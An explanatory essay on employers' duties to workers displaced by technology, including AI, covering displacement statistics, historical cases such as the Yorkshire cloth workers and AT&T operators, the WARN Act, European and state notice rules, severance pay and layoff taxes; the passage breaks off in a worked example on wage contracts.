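# The duties of firms toward workers displaced by technology

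## Job displacement and the three parties who might pay for it

Job displacement is the loss of an established job because the employer no longer needs that worker to do the work. The cause may be a machine, cheaper imports, a merger or a plant closure, but not the worker's conduct. By default, the worker bears the cost, losing wages and often the value of skills built up over years. Laws and agreements in many countries shift some of that cost to others by requiring notice, severance pay, retraining or contributions to a fund, but the division varies widely by country and industry. Artificial intelligence complicates the division because frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, mostly sell to other employers and do not employ the people whose work their products take over.

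### What counts as displacement

Dismissal for cause is the easiest to distinguish from displacement, because the employer still wants the work done and fires the worker for a reason such as theft or persistent absence. Cyclical layoff is harder to distinguish. Demand for the product drops for a while, and the employer sends home workers who could return when orders recover. If they are never recalled, the layoff has become displacement, though often nobody can say exactly when.

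Reduced hiring is even harder to see. A firm that installs new software and then leaves vacancies unfilled as people retire has cut jobs without dismissing anyone. The loss falls on applicants, most of whom will never know about it. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) reports hires separately (5.3 million in January 2026) but combines layoffs with discharges for cause. A fall in hires may be a real harm caused by a new technology, but it doesn't identify the people who have a claim.

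The main official American count of displaced workers comes from a supplement to the monthly household survey, which the government has run every two years since 1984. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) defines displaced workers as wage and salary earners aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. By that measure, employers displaced 7.4 million people from January 2023 to December 2025, 1.2 million more than in the previous survey period. About 3.3 million of them had held the job for at least three years. Among these longer-serving workers, 44 percent were displaced because the employer abolished their position or shift, 33 percent because the plant or company closed or moved, and 23 percent because there was too little work.

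None of those categories is specific to jobs taken over by machines. A position may be abolished because of new software, a reorganisation or a budget cut, and "insufficient work" includes many ordinary cyclical layoffs. The 7.4 million are therefore people who lost jobs through no fault of their own, and the figure doesn't show how many were displaced by technology. This matters for any programme with a trigger, meaning a condition a worker must meet before getting help, such as proof that imports or a machine caused the job loss.

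### What displaced workers lose

In January 2026, 66 percent of the longer-serving displaced workers were back in work, 18 percent were unemployed and 16 percent had left the labour force. Only 57 percent of those aged 55 to 64 had a job. Of the people who had moved from one full-time job to another and reported their earlier pay, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent two years earlier.

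Comparing displaced workers' old pay with their new pay understates the damage, though, because most people who keep their jobs get raises. It is more useful to compare their new pay with what they would have earned without the job loss. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) did this in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, using Pennsylvania administrative records that linked workers' earnings histories to information about their employers. They found that long-serving workers who left distressed firms had long-term earnings losses averaging 25 percent per year.

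The shortfall stayed at about a quarter of expected earnings each year and did not compound. For someone who would have earned $60,000 a year, that is $15,000 a year, so a one-off payment of three months' wages covers only one year's loss. The losses also began before the workers left, so a scheme that measures pay at dismissal will start from a figure that has already fallen. Local labour-market conditions and the worker's former industry affected the size of the loss more than age and sex, which made only a small difference.

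The 25 percent figure is a poor estimate of the loss for displaced workers in general, because Pennsylvania in the 1980s was a hard place to lose a factory job and long-serving workers at failing firms have the most to lose. But economists have since measured large and lasting losses in Connecticut in 2000–2001, in the United States as a whole from 1980 to 2005, and in Washington State during the Great Recession. In Washington, displaced workers still earned 16 percent less than stably employed ones five years after losing their jobs.

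Some firms pay more than others for the same worker, and workers displaced from those firms lose that premium. The lost premium explains about half the lost earnings of people laid off from manufacturing and less than half across the economy, so most of the economy-wide loss would remain even if every displaced worker found an employer that paid as well as the old one. Retraining alone cannot be expected to restore the lost premium, because the premium did not depend on the worker's skills.

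### Who could pay, and for what

Besides the worker, three parties could bear this cost: the adopting firm, the technology maker and the state. The adopting firm is the employer that introduces a technology and cuts jobs as a result. It knows who the workers are and when they will lose their jobs, and it keeps the wages it saves. The technology maker develops or sells the technology, earns something from every adopter, and usually has no relationship with the people displaced. When a bank replaces its call centre with an AI system, the bank is the adopting firm and the AI developer is the technology maker. The state can help workers whose employer has gone bankrupt, and it can spread the cost over all taxpayers, including those who gained from cheaper goods. Whether any of the three ought to pay is a separate question of fairness and incentives.

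What they might owe comes in four kinds:

- A duty to warn obliges the employer to announce job cuts ahead of time. It costs the firm some flexibility and perhaps some weeks of wages.
- A duty to pay puts money directly in the hands of the person who lost the job.
- A duty to keep or re-place the worker means holding the person on the payroll, moving them to another post, or finding them one elsewhere.
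- A duty to contribute to a fund works by formula, on payroll, output or sales, and the money may go to workers who never had any connection with the contributor.

An employer can fulfil any of these duties. A technology maker would struggle to warn workers whose names it does not know, or to find them new jobs. Contributing to a fund is the only duty that does not require knowing who the workers are.

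Each duty also needs a statute, a contract or custom to make it bind. A statute covers every firm within its scope, willing or not. A contract, usually a union agreement, covers only the firms that signed it, but it can be far more detailed. Workers get one only if they have bargaining power. Custom is what employers do because it is usual or because they want their neighbours' good opinion, and they can stop when it becomes expensive.

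English textile workers found all of these inadequate. In 1786 they complained, in the Leeds Intelligencer's *A Petition Against Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Workers, 1786* (2017), that machines for preparing wool had put thousands of them out of work. Five years later 61 firms signed *Support for Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Merchants, 1791* (2017), by the Cloth Merchants of Leeds, announcing that they would introduce cloth-dressing machines. They promised that if work then became scarce for a time, they would give "a Preference" to settled inhabitants of the parish who had not opposed the scheme. This duty to find workers new jobs rested only on the merchants' word.

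Parliament repealed the old regulations of the woollen trade in 1809. Randall (2006), in *'Engines of Mischief'*, describes how Yorkshire's croppers, who finished cloth by hand, then faced shearing frames that would destroy their trade. Histories of the period credit the cloth workers with proposing a tax on machine-dressed cloth, usually put at sixpence a yard, to support the men displaced by the machines, but Parliament passed no such law. In Nottinghamshire the framework knitters, who made stockings, got a bill to regulate their trade as far as the House of Lords, which rejected it in July 1812. A few months earlier Parliament had made breaking knitting frames a capital crime. Thompson (1963), in *Une armée de justiciers*, the French edition of his chapter on these Luddite revolts, reckons that almost the whole older code of protection for workers disappeared within ten years.

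### The telephone operators

A century later, one of the largest automation projects in American history displaced workers who had almost as little legal protection. By the early 1920s, the telephone company AT&T was the country's biggest employer. About half its workers were operators, nearly all of them women, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced them with mechanical switching and dial telephones in over half of the national network.

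No federal statute required notice or severance pay, and the operators had little contract protection because company unions had displaced their independent unions in the early 1920s. They had to rely on custom. Telephone companies "sought the cooperation" of local businesses in finding jobs for the women. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that a year later 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 were working in other industries, and 27 were in neither group. Many of those who found work had first been unemployed and then earned less.

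Seventy-eight women are too few to settle much. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied the whole change-over. They used company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to work out when each city switched to dial. The timing depended a good deal on chance. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. The researchers could therefore compare cities that had switched with similar cities that had not yet switched. They focused on 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people because smaller cities usually switched all at once. Of these, 261 had switched by 1940.

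To learn what happened to women already working as operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in the next census ten years later. Most women changed their surnames when they married, so the usual matching methods did not work. Instead, they used a public genealogy site where descendants had linked their relatives' records to trace more than 27,000 operators. They compared these operators with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood.

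Operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators a decade later, a drop of about a third relative to operators elsewhere. Those over 25 at the start were roughly 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women who still worked tended to be in lower-paying occupations. The chance of holding another job in the telephone industry rose by only about one point. These effects look modest partly because so many women of the period left paid work anyway. Only 41 percent of the comparison sample had a job ten years later. The loss was concentrated among women who would have made a career as operators.

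Younger women fared differently. After a city switched, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent, and nearly 2 percent of all jobs for young, white, American-born women (the group AT&T mostly hired) disappeared at once. Yet employment did not fall among those who came of age afterwards, who became typists and secretaries or took lower-paid restaurant work. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that their wages dropped, although wage records are limited. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and where the Depression had weakened demand, so it depended on whether other employers wanted workers at the time.

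The employment rate of young women in such a city would have shown no harm. The losses fell on existing operators, especially older ones, and general job growth did not make up for those losses. This is a fairly strong reason for firms to owe duties to the people who hold the jobs when the machine arrives, and a weaker reason to charge firms for jobs that are never created. But telephone operators were a small share of all workers, and a technology that removed entry-level jobs in many occupations at once might leave later cohorts with fewer other jobs to take.

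AT&T could also have done more at moderate cost. Converting an exchange took two to three years of preparation, so the company knew long in advance which women would lose their jobs. Turnover among operators ran as high as 40 percent a year. At that rate, a company that stopped permanent hiring three years ahead would have been left with about 22 percent of its staff (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), close to the 20 percent it would have needed if dial equipment cut the number of operators by 80 percent, the most its engineers expected in large cities. Attrition would have worked less well in practice, because the company would have needed temporary staff to connect calls until the last day, and the women least likely to quit had the most to lose. Still, a duty to keep existing operators would have cost far less than the number of abolished jobs suggests.

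AT&T owned both the local telephone companies and the equipment manufacturer Western Electric, so a charge on either the maker of the technology or the firm adopting it would have reached the same shareholders. Where the maker and the adopter are separate companies, a law or agreement has to charge one of them or leave the cost to the state or the worker. Later arrangements have made that choice in different ways.

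| Duty | Kind | Who pays | Who receives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of a closure or mass layoff | Warn | Adopting firm | Workers, and often public authorities | Mostly statute |
| Severance pay | Pay | Adopting firm | The dismissed worker | Statute, contract or custom, depending on the country |
| Layoff tax, a charge for each worker laid off | Contribute | Adopting firm | A public fund | Statute |
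| Union guarantees in exchange for new machines | Keep or re-place, sometimes pay | Adopting firm | Existing workers under the agreement | Contract |
| Levy on record companies | Contribute | Technology maker | A fund for musicians | Contract |
| Levy on coal and steel producers | Contribute | All producers in the industry | A common fund, partly for displaced workers | Treaty |
| Training levy | Contribute | Employers generally, usually on payroll | Training schemes and their trainees | Statute or contract |
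| Trade adjustment assistance | Pay, with training | State | Workers certified as displaced by imports or offshoring | Statute |
| Token tax, on the text or data AI models process for customers | Contribute | Frontier AI developers or their customers | A public fund | Proposals for a statute |

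## Advance notice of closures and layoffs

Advance notice laws set how long before a closure or mass layoff an employer must warn its workers and, often, the authorities. No federal law required AT&T to give its operators such notice. Half a century later, the Trade Act of 1974 asked, but did not require, firms moving operations abroad to give affected workers and the government at least 60 days' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007).

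Bills to make notice compulsory failed repeatedly. In 1985 the House of Representatives narrowly rejected one with a 90-day period. Supporters then attached a 60-day rule to a large trade bill, and in May 1988 President Reagan vetoed the whole bill, citing the notice rule as a main reason. The Senate fell five votes short of overriding him. Democratic leaders brought the notice rule back as a separate bill, which passed with more than two-thirds of the vote in each chamber. With an election three months away, Reagan let it become law without his signature on 4 August 1988. It took effect in February 1989.

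Opponents, mainly employers' groups and the administration, predicted that a struggling firm that announced a closure would lose its customers, suppliers and credit, and so fail sooner. They also predicted that the best workers would leave at once, that the others would slack off or damage equipment, and that employers would hire fewer people if layoffs became harder. Supporters thought these harms were small compared with the value of giving workers a few weeks to look for another job.

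### How the WARN Act works

The 1988 law is the *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (WARN Act). Under its current text (U.S. Congress, 2024), an employer works out in four steps whether it owes notice.

1. It counts its employees. The Act covers firms with 100 or more, leaving out part-timers, or with 100 or more who together work at least 4,000 hours a week. "Part-time" includes anyone who has worked there for fewer than six of the past twelve months, so a full-time recruit of four months does not count.
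2. It counts the job losses. Dismissals count unless they are for cause, and so do layoffs of more than six months and cuts of more than half in a person's hours that last six months. Resignations and retirements don't count.
3. It compares the losses at a single site over any 30 days with two thresholds. A "plant closing" is the shutdown of a site, or of an operating unit within it, that costs at least 50 people their jobs. A "mass layoff" is any other cut that takes at least 500 jobs, or at least 50 jobs if they make up 33 percent of the site's workforce.
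4. If it meets either threshold, it gives 60 days' written notice to the union, or to each affected worker where there is no union. It also notifies the state office that helps displaced workers and the chief elected official of the local government.

Under the Act, smaller groups of job losses at a site within 90 days are added together unless the employer shows that they had separate causes and were not an attempt to evade the Act. This rule is meant to stop employers from splitting one large layoff into several small ones.

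Three exceptions allow employers to give less than 60 days' notice. An employer that is closing a site may delay notice if it was seeking capital or new business that might have saved the site, and reasonably believed that an announcement would prevent it from getting either. This exception addresses the opponents' first prediction. The second exception covers business circumstances that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and the third covers natural disasters. In each case the employer must still give as much notice as it can and explain why the period is short. Replacing workers with a machine will rarely qualify, since a firm has to choose, buy and install the machine first.

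The Act's thresholds matter more than its exceptions. Suppose an insurer buys claims-processing software for an office of 300 full-time staff. Layoffs there would meet the 33 percent threshold only if they included at least 99 people.

| What the insurer does | Notice required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses 98 people from across the office | No | 98 is 32.7 percent of the staff |
| Dismisses 99 people from across the office | Yes | 99 is 33 percent |
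| Shuts a claims unit of 50 and dismisses everyone in it | Yes | Closing an operating unit needs only 50 losses |
| Shuts a claims unit of 49 and dismisses everyone in it | No | One short of 50 |
| Dismisses 60 people on 1 March and 45 on 1 May | Yes, unless the causes were separate | 105 losses within 90 days |
| Dismisses 60 people on 1 March and 45 on 1 June | No | The two dates are 92 days apart |
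| Dismisses 60 people and leaves 45 vacancies unfilled | No | Unfilled vacancies are not job losses |

Larger employers can dismiss more people without notice. An employer with 2,000 people at one site can dismiss 499 of them without notice. A company that cuts 40 jobs at each of 25 offices can dismiss 1,000, because no single site loses 50 jobs. Layoffs caused by software that does the same task in every branch are therefore more likely to fall outside the notice requirement than the closure of a steel mill, which is the kind of event Congress had in mind.

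### What happens when an employer gives no notice

No government agency enforces the Act. Workers, their union or the local government must sue in federal court, and the court cannot stop the closure. A worker who wins gets back pay for each day of missing notice, up to 60 days and never more than half the days he or she worked for the employer. The employer also owes the benefits for that period, including medical bills that its health plan would have paid. The judge subtracts any wages for the same days and any payment the employer made voluntarily. A separate penalty of up to $500 a day goes to the local government, but the employer avoids it by paying the workers what it owes them within three weeks.

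Courts have not agreed on how to count the days of back pay owed to workers who don't get the required 60 days' notice. Most of the appeals courts that had ruled on the point by 2003 counted only working days, which comes to about 42 days' pay for a worker given no notice. One counted every calendar day. For someone earning $200 a day, the two methods give $8,400 and $12,000.

An employer that breaks the notice rule owes roughly the wages it would have paid had it complied, and only if somebody sues. It has a reason to comply if it expects useful work from people on notice, because it gets two months of output for the money. An employer that expects little work from them loses almost nothing by dismissing them the same day, and saves money if nobody sues.

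### Whether employers comply

*The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003), by Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), is still the fullest audit. GAO estimated which of the 8,350 mass layoffs and closures in government records for 2001 met the Act's tests, and matched them with the notices that employers had sent to the states. Only 24 percent of the events fell under the Act. It applied to 82 percent of closures but 13 percent of mass layoffs, mostly because of the one-third rule, which left about 415,000 workers without a right to notice.

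Employers gave notice in 717 of the 1,974 closures and layoffs that seemed to require it, or 36 percent. About 68 percent of those notices came at least 60 days ahead. So around 490 of all 8,350 closures and layoffs, or 6 percent, fell under the Act and had the full 60 days' notice.

That probably understates compliance somewhat. Employers sent the states 5,349 notices that year, far more than the number of events that required one. GAO took this as a sign that many employers gave notice when they were unsure whether they had to, but some of those notices may have been for covered events that the matching missed. Some employers had also paid workers instead of warning them, or had given them severance in exchange for signing away their rights. These workers got money, but the state had no chance to send advisers to the workplace before they left.

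GAO also asked 23 employers that had given notice what happened afterward. Some workers resigned early at 17 of them, but only two employers called this a hardship, and two reported sabotage. Estimates of the cost of the notice itself averaged less than $1,300. These answers don't match the predictions made in 1988, though the employers with the most to fear from giving notice may be missing, since those surveyed had chosen to comply.

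The evidence on whether the Act increased advance notice is mixed. Economists who studied its first three years, up to 1991, found almost no change in notice. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Advance Layoff Notice Provision and the WARN Act* (2024) followed the same survey of displaced workers to 2022. It found that the share who had received written notice at least 30 days ahead rose from about 9 percent in 1990–1991 to about 20 percent in 1992–1993, and has stayed near that level. The rise appeared in every region at the same time, as one would expect from a federal law. The delay makes the link less certain, but it has a plausible explanation, since a third of employers in an early survey did not know or understand the rules and few workers sued before 1991. Even if the Act caused the rise, about four in five displaced workers still get no such notice.

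More recent figures cover only employers that file notices. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found that over 60 percent of notices in 2024 came at least 60 days ahead, while another cluster came on the day of the layoff. Workers still sue over notice they did not receive. *Layoff Surge Spurs Fresh Push to Update Federal, State WARN Acts* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports Bloomberg's count of more than 200 federal lawsuits citing the Act in the year to December 2025.

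### State laws and the European directive

Fifteen states have their own notice laws, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2025). New York requires 90 days' notice from employers with 50 or more staff, and it now asks them whether AI or automation caused the layoff. California, Iowa and Vermont have dropped the one-third rule, so the insurer in the example would have owed notice for 98 dismissals there. New Jersey also requires severance pay.

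Longer required notice periods have had their intended effect. After New York's law took effect in 2009, the median notice in the state rose from about 60 days to about 90, while Illinois, which kept 60 days, saw no such rise. It is less clear whether wider coverage gets notice to more workers. The Cleveland Fed researchers studied three large states with their own laws and found no convincing increase in the share of displaced workers who got notice. Malik and Rabier (2025), in *A Word of WARN-ing*, pooled seven states that passed laws between 2003 and 2019 and found an increase of about four percentage points. Most of their estimates exclude layoffs that the state laws were unlikely to cover, so their figure is closer to the effect on covered workers than on everyone who lost a job.

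The European Union takes a different approach and goes further. Its rules date from 1975, after the Dutch chemical group AKZO planned to dismiss about 5,000 workers in several countries, compared the cost of dismissal in each, and made its cuts where they were cheapest. The current directive on collective redundancies, from 1998, sets minimum rules that each member state writes into its own law. A state can choose between two tests for which layoffs are covered. One counts dismissals over 30 days: at least 10 at a workplace of 21 to 99 people, 10 percent at one of 100 to 299, and 30 at one of 300 or more. The other requires at least 20 dismissals over 90 days at a workplace of any size. Under the first test, the insurer's office of 300 would reach the threshold at 30 dismissals instead of 99.

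The employer must consult the workers' representatives "in good time with a view to reaching an agreement". The talks must cover at least whether the firm can avoid or reduce the dismissals, and how to soften the effects through redeployment or retraining. The employer must explain in writing why it plans the cuts, how many people it means to dismiss, how it will choose them and how it will calculate any redundancy pay. It must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals generally cannot take effect until 30 days later.

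In 2005 the European Court of Justice ruled in *Junk*, a German case, that an employer must finish consulting before it gives anyone notice of dismissal. A European works council hears about planned layoffs while it can still propose alternatives, whereas an American union typically learns of them after the employer has decided. But under the EU directive on collective redundancies, an employer that has consulted properly can go ahead with every planned dismissal without reaching agreement. National law sets the penalties for violations.

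In the United States, the main proposal for change is U.S. Congress' *Fair Warning Act of 2025* (2025), numbered H.R. 5761. Emilia Sykes, an Ohio Democrat, introduced it in October 2025 with two cosponsors from her own party. As the law firm Proskauer sets out, the bill would:

- cover employers with 50 or more staff, part-timers included, or an annual payroll of at least $2 million;
- require notice when a site closing costs 5 jobs, when a site loses 10 jobs in 90 days, or when a company loses 250 jobs in all, wherever they are;
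- count remote workers towards the site that manages them;
- lengthen notice to 90 days;
- add 30 days' pay to the damages, and stop employers from using arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep workers out of court.

Every row of the insurer's table would then require notice, although the 45 unfilled vacancies would still not count. No Republican had cosponsored the bill by December 2025. PolicySoup, a bill tracker, still listed it in committee in June 2026 (*Fair Warning Act of 2025*), and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

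### What notice does for workers

Comparing workers who got notice with those who didn't is a poor test of its effects, because employers may warn the people they value most, who would have found jobs quickly anyway. Malik and Rabier dealt with this by using differences in notice that arose from new state laws. At least 30 days' notice cut the chance of a spell without work by 4 to 7 percentage points, and by about 9 points for low-skilled workers. The estimated effects on later employment and earnings were too imprecise to rely on. The laws changed whether workers got notice in only about 4 cases in 100, so even the short-run estimates rest on a small group.

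Stronger evidence comes from Sweden. In *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (2024, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025), Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues first argue that firms don't offer notice voluntarily, even when it is useful, because the firm bears the cost and the worker gets the benefit. Suppose a worker on notice produces less, by a fraction α of monthly output y, and values notice at σ. Without a law, a firm that gives notice loses αy and gains nothing, so it gives none. A law gives the worker a right to notice, which the firm must honour or pay the worker to give up.

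If notice costs the firm 10,000 kronor in lost output and is worth 25,000 to the worker, the firm gives notice. If it costs the firm 40,000, both are at least as well off if the firm instead pays the worker 25,000 to leave at once. On this view, pay in place of notice is not necessarily evasion, provided the worker can really refuse it. However, the firm may also respond wastefully, by postponing the layoff and keeping someone in a job that no longer needs doing.

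Swedish law gives workers between one and six months' notice, depending on length of service. Many agreements for private-sector white-collar staff add six months for workers over 55 who have ten years' service. So someone dismissed just after turning 55 may get much more notice than an otherwise similar colleague dismissed just before. One study compared 10,275 white-collar workers aged 52 to 58 who received notice between 2005 and 2016.

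Being over 55 lengthened actual notice by 2.6 months, from a base of 6.7. It also raised severance by about half a month's pay, which is evidence that some firms paid workers in place of giving full notice. Over the next two years, workers just over 55 spent 1.2 fewer months without work than those just under 55, who typically spent 6.8. They did not take longer to find a new job, and they took a wage cut of 6.1 percent on moving, compared with 9.3 percent for the younger group, so their new jobs paid about 3 percent more. Their total gain was 1.6 months' earnings, of which 59 percent came from less time without work, 27 percent from severance and 14 percent from better wages.

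To separate the effects of notice from those of severance pay, Cederlöf and colleagues studied workers under 55 who lost their jobs alongside many older colleagues. Unions bargain for the whole group, so these younger workers received more severance for a reason other than their notice. Each extra month of notice cut time without work by 0.6 months and raised the wage in the next job by 1.7 percent. An extra month's pay in severance lengthened time without work by 1.5 months and did not raise wages.

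The severance result applies to people whose packages grew through bargaining, who may have the least use for notice. Card, Chetty and Weber's earlier study of a compulsory severance scheme found a much smaller delay in returning to work, about ten days for two months' pay. The comparison between notice and severance is a good reason to prefer notice to an equal sum of money if the aim is to get people back to work. It doesn't show that workers are better off without the money, since some may use it for a longer break or a more careful search.

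Advance notice seems to work because people search more effectively while they still have a job. Using three different methods, researchers found that the same amount of searching was 12 to 29 percent more likely to lead to a new job if the person was employed rather than unemployed.

The firm pays for this in lost output. Comparing revenue per worker at firms that had made equally large cuts but kept notified workers for different lengths of time, the study put the fall in a notified worker's productivity at between 27 and 46 percent, with an average of 37. The opponents of the American law were right about this much, at least for notice periods far longer than 60 days. Firms also postponed layoffs, which cost roughly 0.29 of a month's earnings for each month of delay. Older workers stayed 1.32 months longer at the old firm, so the sum for society, in months of pay per worker, is

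1.60 × (1 − 0.274) − 0.37 × 1.32 − 0.29 × 1.32 ≈ 0.29.

The net gain from notice is the workers' gain, excluding severance because it only moves money from firm to worker, minus the output lost while they were on notice and the cost of delay. It comes to about a third of a month's pay, but the standard error is 0.35 of a month's pay, so the true figure could be zero or somewhat below it. The benefits to workers are much better established than the net benefit to the economy.

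These numbers may not hold in the United States. The Swedish workers were older, well-paid office staff who already had more than six months' notice, and the study did not measure whether longer notice makes firms hire less. An American worker going from no notice to 60 days might gain more from each day than the Swedish workers did, because the first weeks of a job search could matter most, but the study has no evidence on that.

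### Time, but no share of the savings

An employer's cost under a notice law depends on wages and the length of the notice, not on what it saves by cutting the job. If a firm replaces a worker earning $60,000 a year with software, sixty days' notice is worth nearly $10,000 in wages, and the worker has to work for it. The firm would owe the same notice if the software saved it ten times as much. Its savings start two months later, and it then keeps all of them, year after year.

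Displaced workers' losses last much longer than the notice period. In Sweden, workers over 55 had an advantage in wages and yearly earnings over those under 55, but it had disappeared two years after notice. By then, displaced workers in both groups were earning about a quarter less than before they lost their jobs.

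## Severance pay, layoff taxes and limits on dismissal

An employer may still have legal duties after the notice period ends. Suppose the insurer that bought claims-processing software wants to dismiss a claims handler who earns $60,000 a year. Under a severance rule, the insurer must pay the handler a sum on dismissal, say $15,000. Under a layoff tax, it pays the $15,000 into a public fund instead, and the handler gets whatever unemployment benefit the fund pays to anyone in the same position. Under a limit on dismissal, the insurer may dismiss the handler only for reasons the law accepts, and a court may decide that cheaper software is not one of them.

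Severance pay, layoff taxes and limits on dismissal help different people. Severance pays the same to a worker who finds a job the next week as to one who searches for a year. A layoff tax pays the worker nothing, but it may stop the firm from dismissing the worker at all. People often confuse these rules, partly because a court that finds a dismissal unlawful usually orders compensation and seldom gives the job back.

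### Severance pay, from custom to statute

Severance pay in the United States began as a payment that employers made voluntarily or unions negotiated. Accounts of its early history usually cite a 1926 agreement between the Chicago clothing maker Hart Schaffner & Marx and the Amalgamated Clothing Workers union. Under it, cutters whose work new machinery had made unnecessary received a payment, usually put at $500 each, to leave. AT&T's operators had no independent union to negotiate such payments.

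Britain made severance a legal right with the Redundancy Payments Act of 1965. The Labour government wanted workers to move out of declining industries and hoped that money would make them less likely to resist. Anyone with two years' service qualified, and the amount depended on age and length of service:

- half a week's pay for each year worked between the ages of 18 and 21;
- one week's pay for each year worked between 22 and 40;
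- one and a half weeks' pay for each year worked from 41 onwards.

The Act capped countable service at 20 years and weekly pay at £40. A man dismissed at 50 after 20 years had 11 years counted at the middle rate and nine at the top rate, so he got 24.5 weeks' pay, or £980 if he earned £40 a week or more.

Under British law, a worker is redundant if the employer's need for people to do a particular kind of work has ended or shrunk, whether because of a machine, a merger or a lost customer. If a worker claims a redundancy payment and the employer says the dismissal had some other reason, the employer has to prove it. These rules avoid most of the problems that would arise if payment depended on whether technology caused the dismissal.

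At first, a Redundancy Fund, financed by a small contribution from all employers, refunded two-thirds or more of each payment. Governments cut the refund in stages and had abolished it by 1990, so the dismissing firm now pays the full amount, or the state does if the firm is insolvent. The formula has barely changed, but the cap on the weekly pay it counts has not kept up with wages. In 1965 the cap was about twice what a male manual worker earned. In April 2025 it was £719, slightly below the median full-time wage, so the same 50-year-old would receive at most about £17,600.

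Germany leaves the amount of severance pay to bargaining. Under the Works Constitution Act of 1972, a company with more than 20 staff that plans a closure, a large cutback or a fundamentally new way of working must negotiate with its works council, which employees elect to represent them. The company can refuse to make an agreement with the council on whether and how the change should go ahead, but it cannot refuse a social plan, which compensates workers for their losses from the change. If the two sides disagree on the plan, a conciliation board with a neutral chair can usually impose one, though it may not set the sum so high that it endangers the company or the remaining jobs.

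Many social plans calculate severance by multiplying years of service by monthly pay and a negotiated factor, often around 0.5. A worker earning €5,000 a month with 20 years' service would then get €50,000, several times the British amount. A prosperous firm may agree to a higher factor, so a social plan can give workers some share of the gains from a new technology, which a fixed formula cannot. But only about four in ten German private-sector employees have a works council, and a social plan requires one.

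### What American employers pay

No federal law requires severance pay, but some firms offer it, typically a week or two of pay for each year of service. In government benefit surveys from the 2000s, between a fifth and a quarter of private-sector workers had jobs with a severance plan, and managers and professionals at large firms were most likely to have one. Employers normally ask workers to give up the right to sue in exchange for severance. Workers over 40 who leave in a group get 45 days to consider the offer and a week after signing to change their minds.

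Temporary staff, contractors and recent recruits usually get no severance, and most employees of small firms get none either. An employer can usually cancel or cut a severance plan before announcing layoffs. Workers fare worse when their employer goes bankrupt. When the retailer Toys "R" Us went into liquidation in 2018, about 33,000 people lost their jobs without severance. After months of protests, two of its owners, the investment firms KKR and Bain Capital, set up a $20 million hardship fund, or about $600 a worker.

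Legislators in New Jersey, where Toys "R" Us had its headquarters, responded in 2020 with the broadest severance law in the country, which took effect in April 2023. An employer with at least 100 staff that dismisses 50 or more people in the state within 30 days owes each of them one week's pay per year of service, with no cap. It owes each worker four more weeks' pay if it gave less than the required 90 days' notice. Workers cannot waive this severance without approval from the state or a court, so an employer that wants a promise not to sue has to offer something extra.

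Under this law, a claims handler earning $60,000 a year with 20 years' service would get about $23,000, but nothing if the insurer dismissed only 49 people. Since the 1970s, Maine has required employers that close large workplaces to give workers a week's pay per year of service. In 1987 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that law by five votes to four, rejecting the argument that only federal law could regulate such benefits.

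### Layoff taxes and their caps

The United States has something close to a layoff tax in its unemployment insurance system. Wisconsin passed the country's first unemployment insurance law in 1932, and its designers wanted employers with many layoffs to pay more. Every state now uses some form of experience rating, which sets an employer's unemployment tax based on the benefits its former workers have drawn.

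Most states keep a running account for each employer. They add the taxes it has paid, subtract the benefits its former workers have received, and divide the balance by its taxable payroll. The lower the result, the higher the next year's tax rate, up to a maximum. The employer therefore repays the cost of a layoff gradually, through higher payroll taxes on its remaining workers.

The maximum rate and the narrow tax base greatly weaken the effect. California taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly pay, at rates from 1.5 to 6.2 percent, or $105 to $434 per worker. In 2025 its unemployment benefit was at most $450 a week for 26 weeks, or $11,700. If a California firm of 100 people dismisses 20 and all 20 draw the full amount, the fund pays out $234,000. Even if the firm's rate rises from the lowest to the highest, it pays only about $26,000 a year more for its remaining 80 workers,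 and would need almost nine years to repay the fund. If the firm was already at the highest rate, its rate does not rise, and other employers cover the cost.

In 1983 the economist Robert Topel estimated that incomplete experience rating accounted for roughly 30 percent of unemployment from temporary layoffs in the United States. The estimate covers workers whose employers expected to call them back, so it is weaker evidence about permanent displacement. A drawback of experience rating is that employers can keep their tax rates down by disputing former workers' claims as well as by dismissing fewer people.

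Other countries have tried narrower charges. Since 2022, France has varied employers' unemployment contributions between 3 and 5.05 percent of pay in seven industries with high turnover. India charges employers for each worker they dismiss and uses the money for retraining.

### Can wages undo a severance law?

Edward Lazear argued in *Job Security Provisions and Employment* (1990) that employers and workers can write a contract that cancels out a compulsory severance payment. Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole argued in *The Joint Design of Unemployment Insurance and Employment Protection* (2008) that a firm should pay a tax equal to the unemployment benefits paid to the workers it lays off.

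The claims handler's job lasts two years and pays $60,000 a year. At the end of the first year, software that can do the work goes on sale, and the insurer decides whether to use it for the second. If dismissed, the handler can earn $45,000 elsewhere, a quarter less, which matches the average loss of the long-serving Pennsylvania workers. With no rules, the insurer buys the software if it costs less than $60,000.

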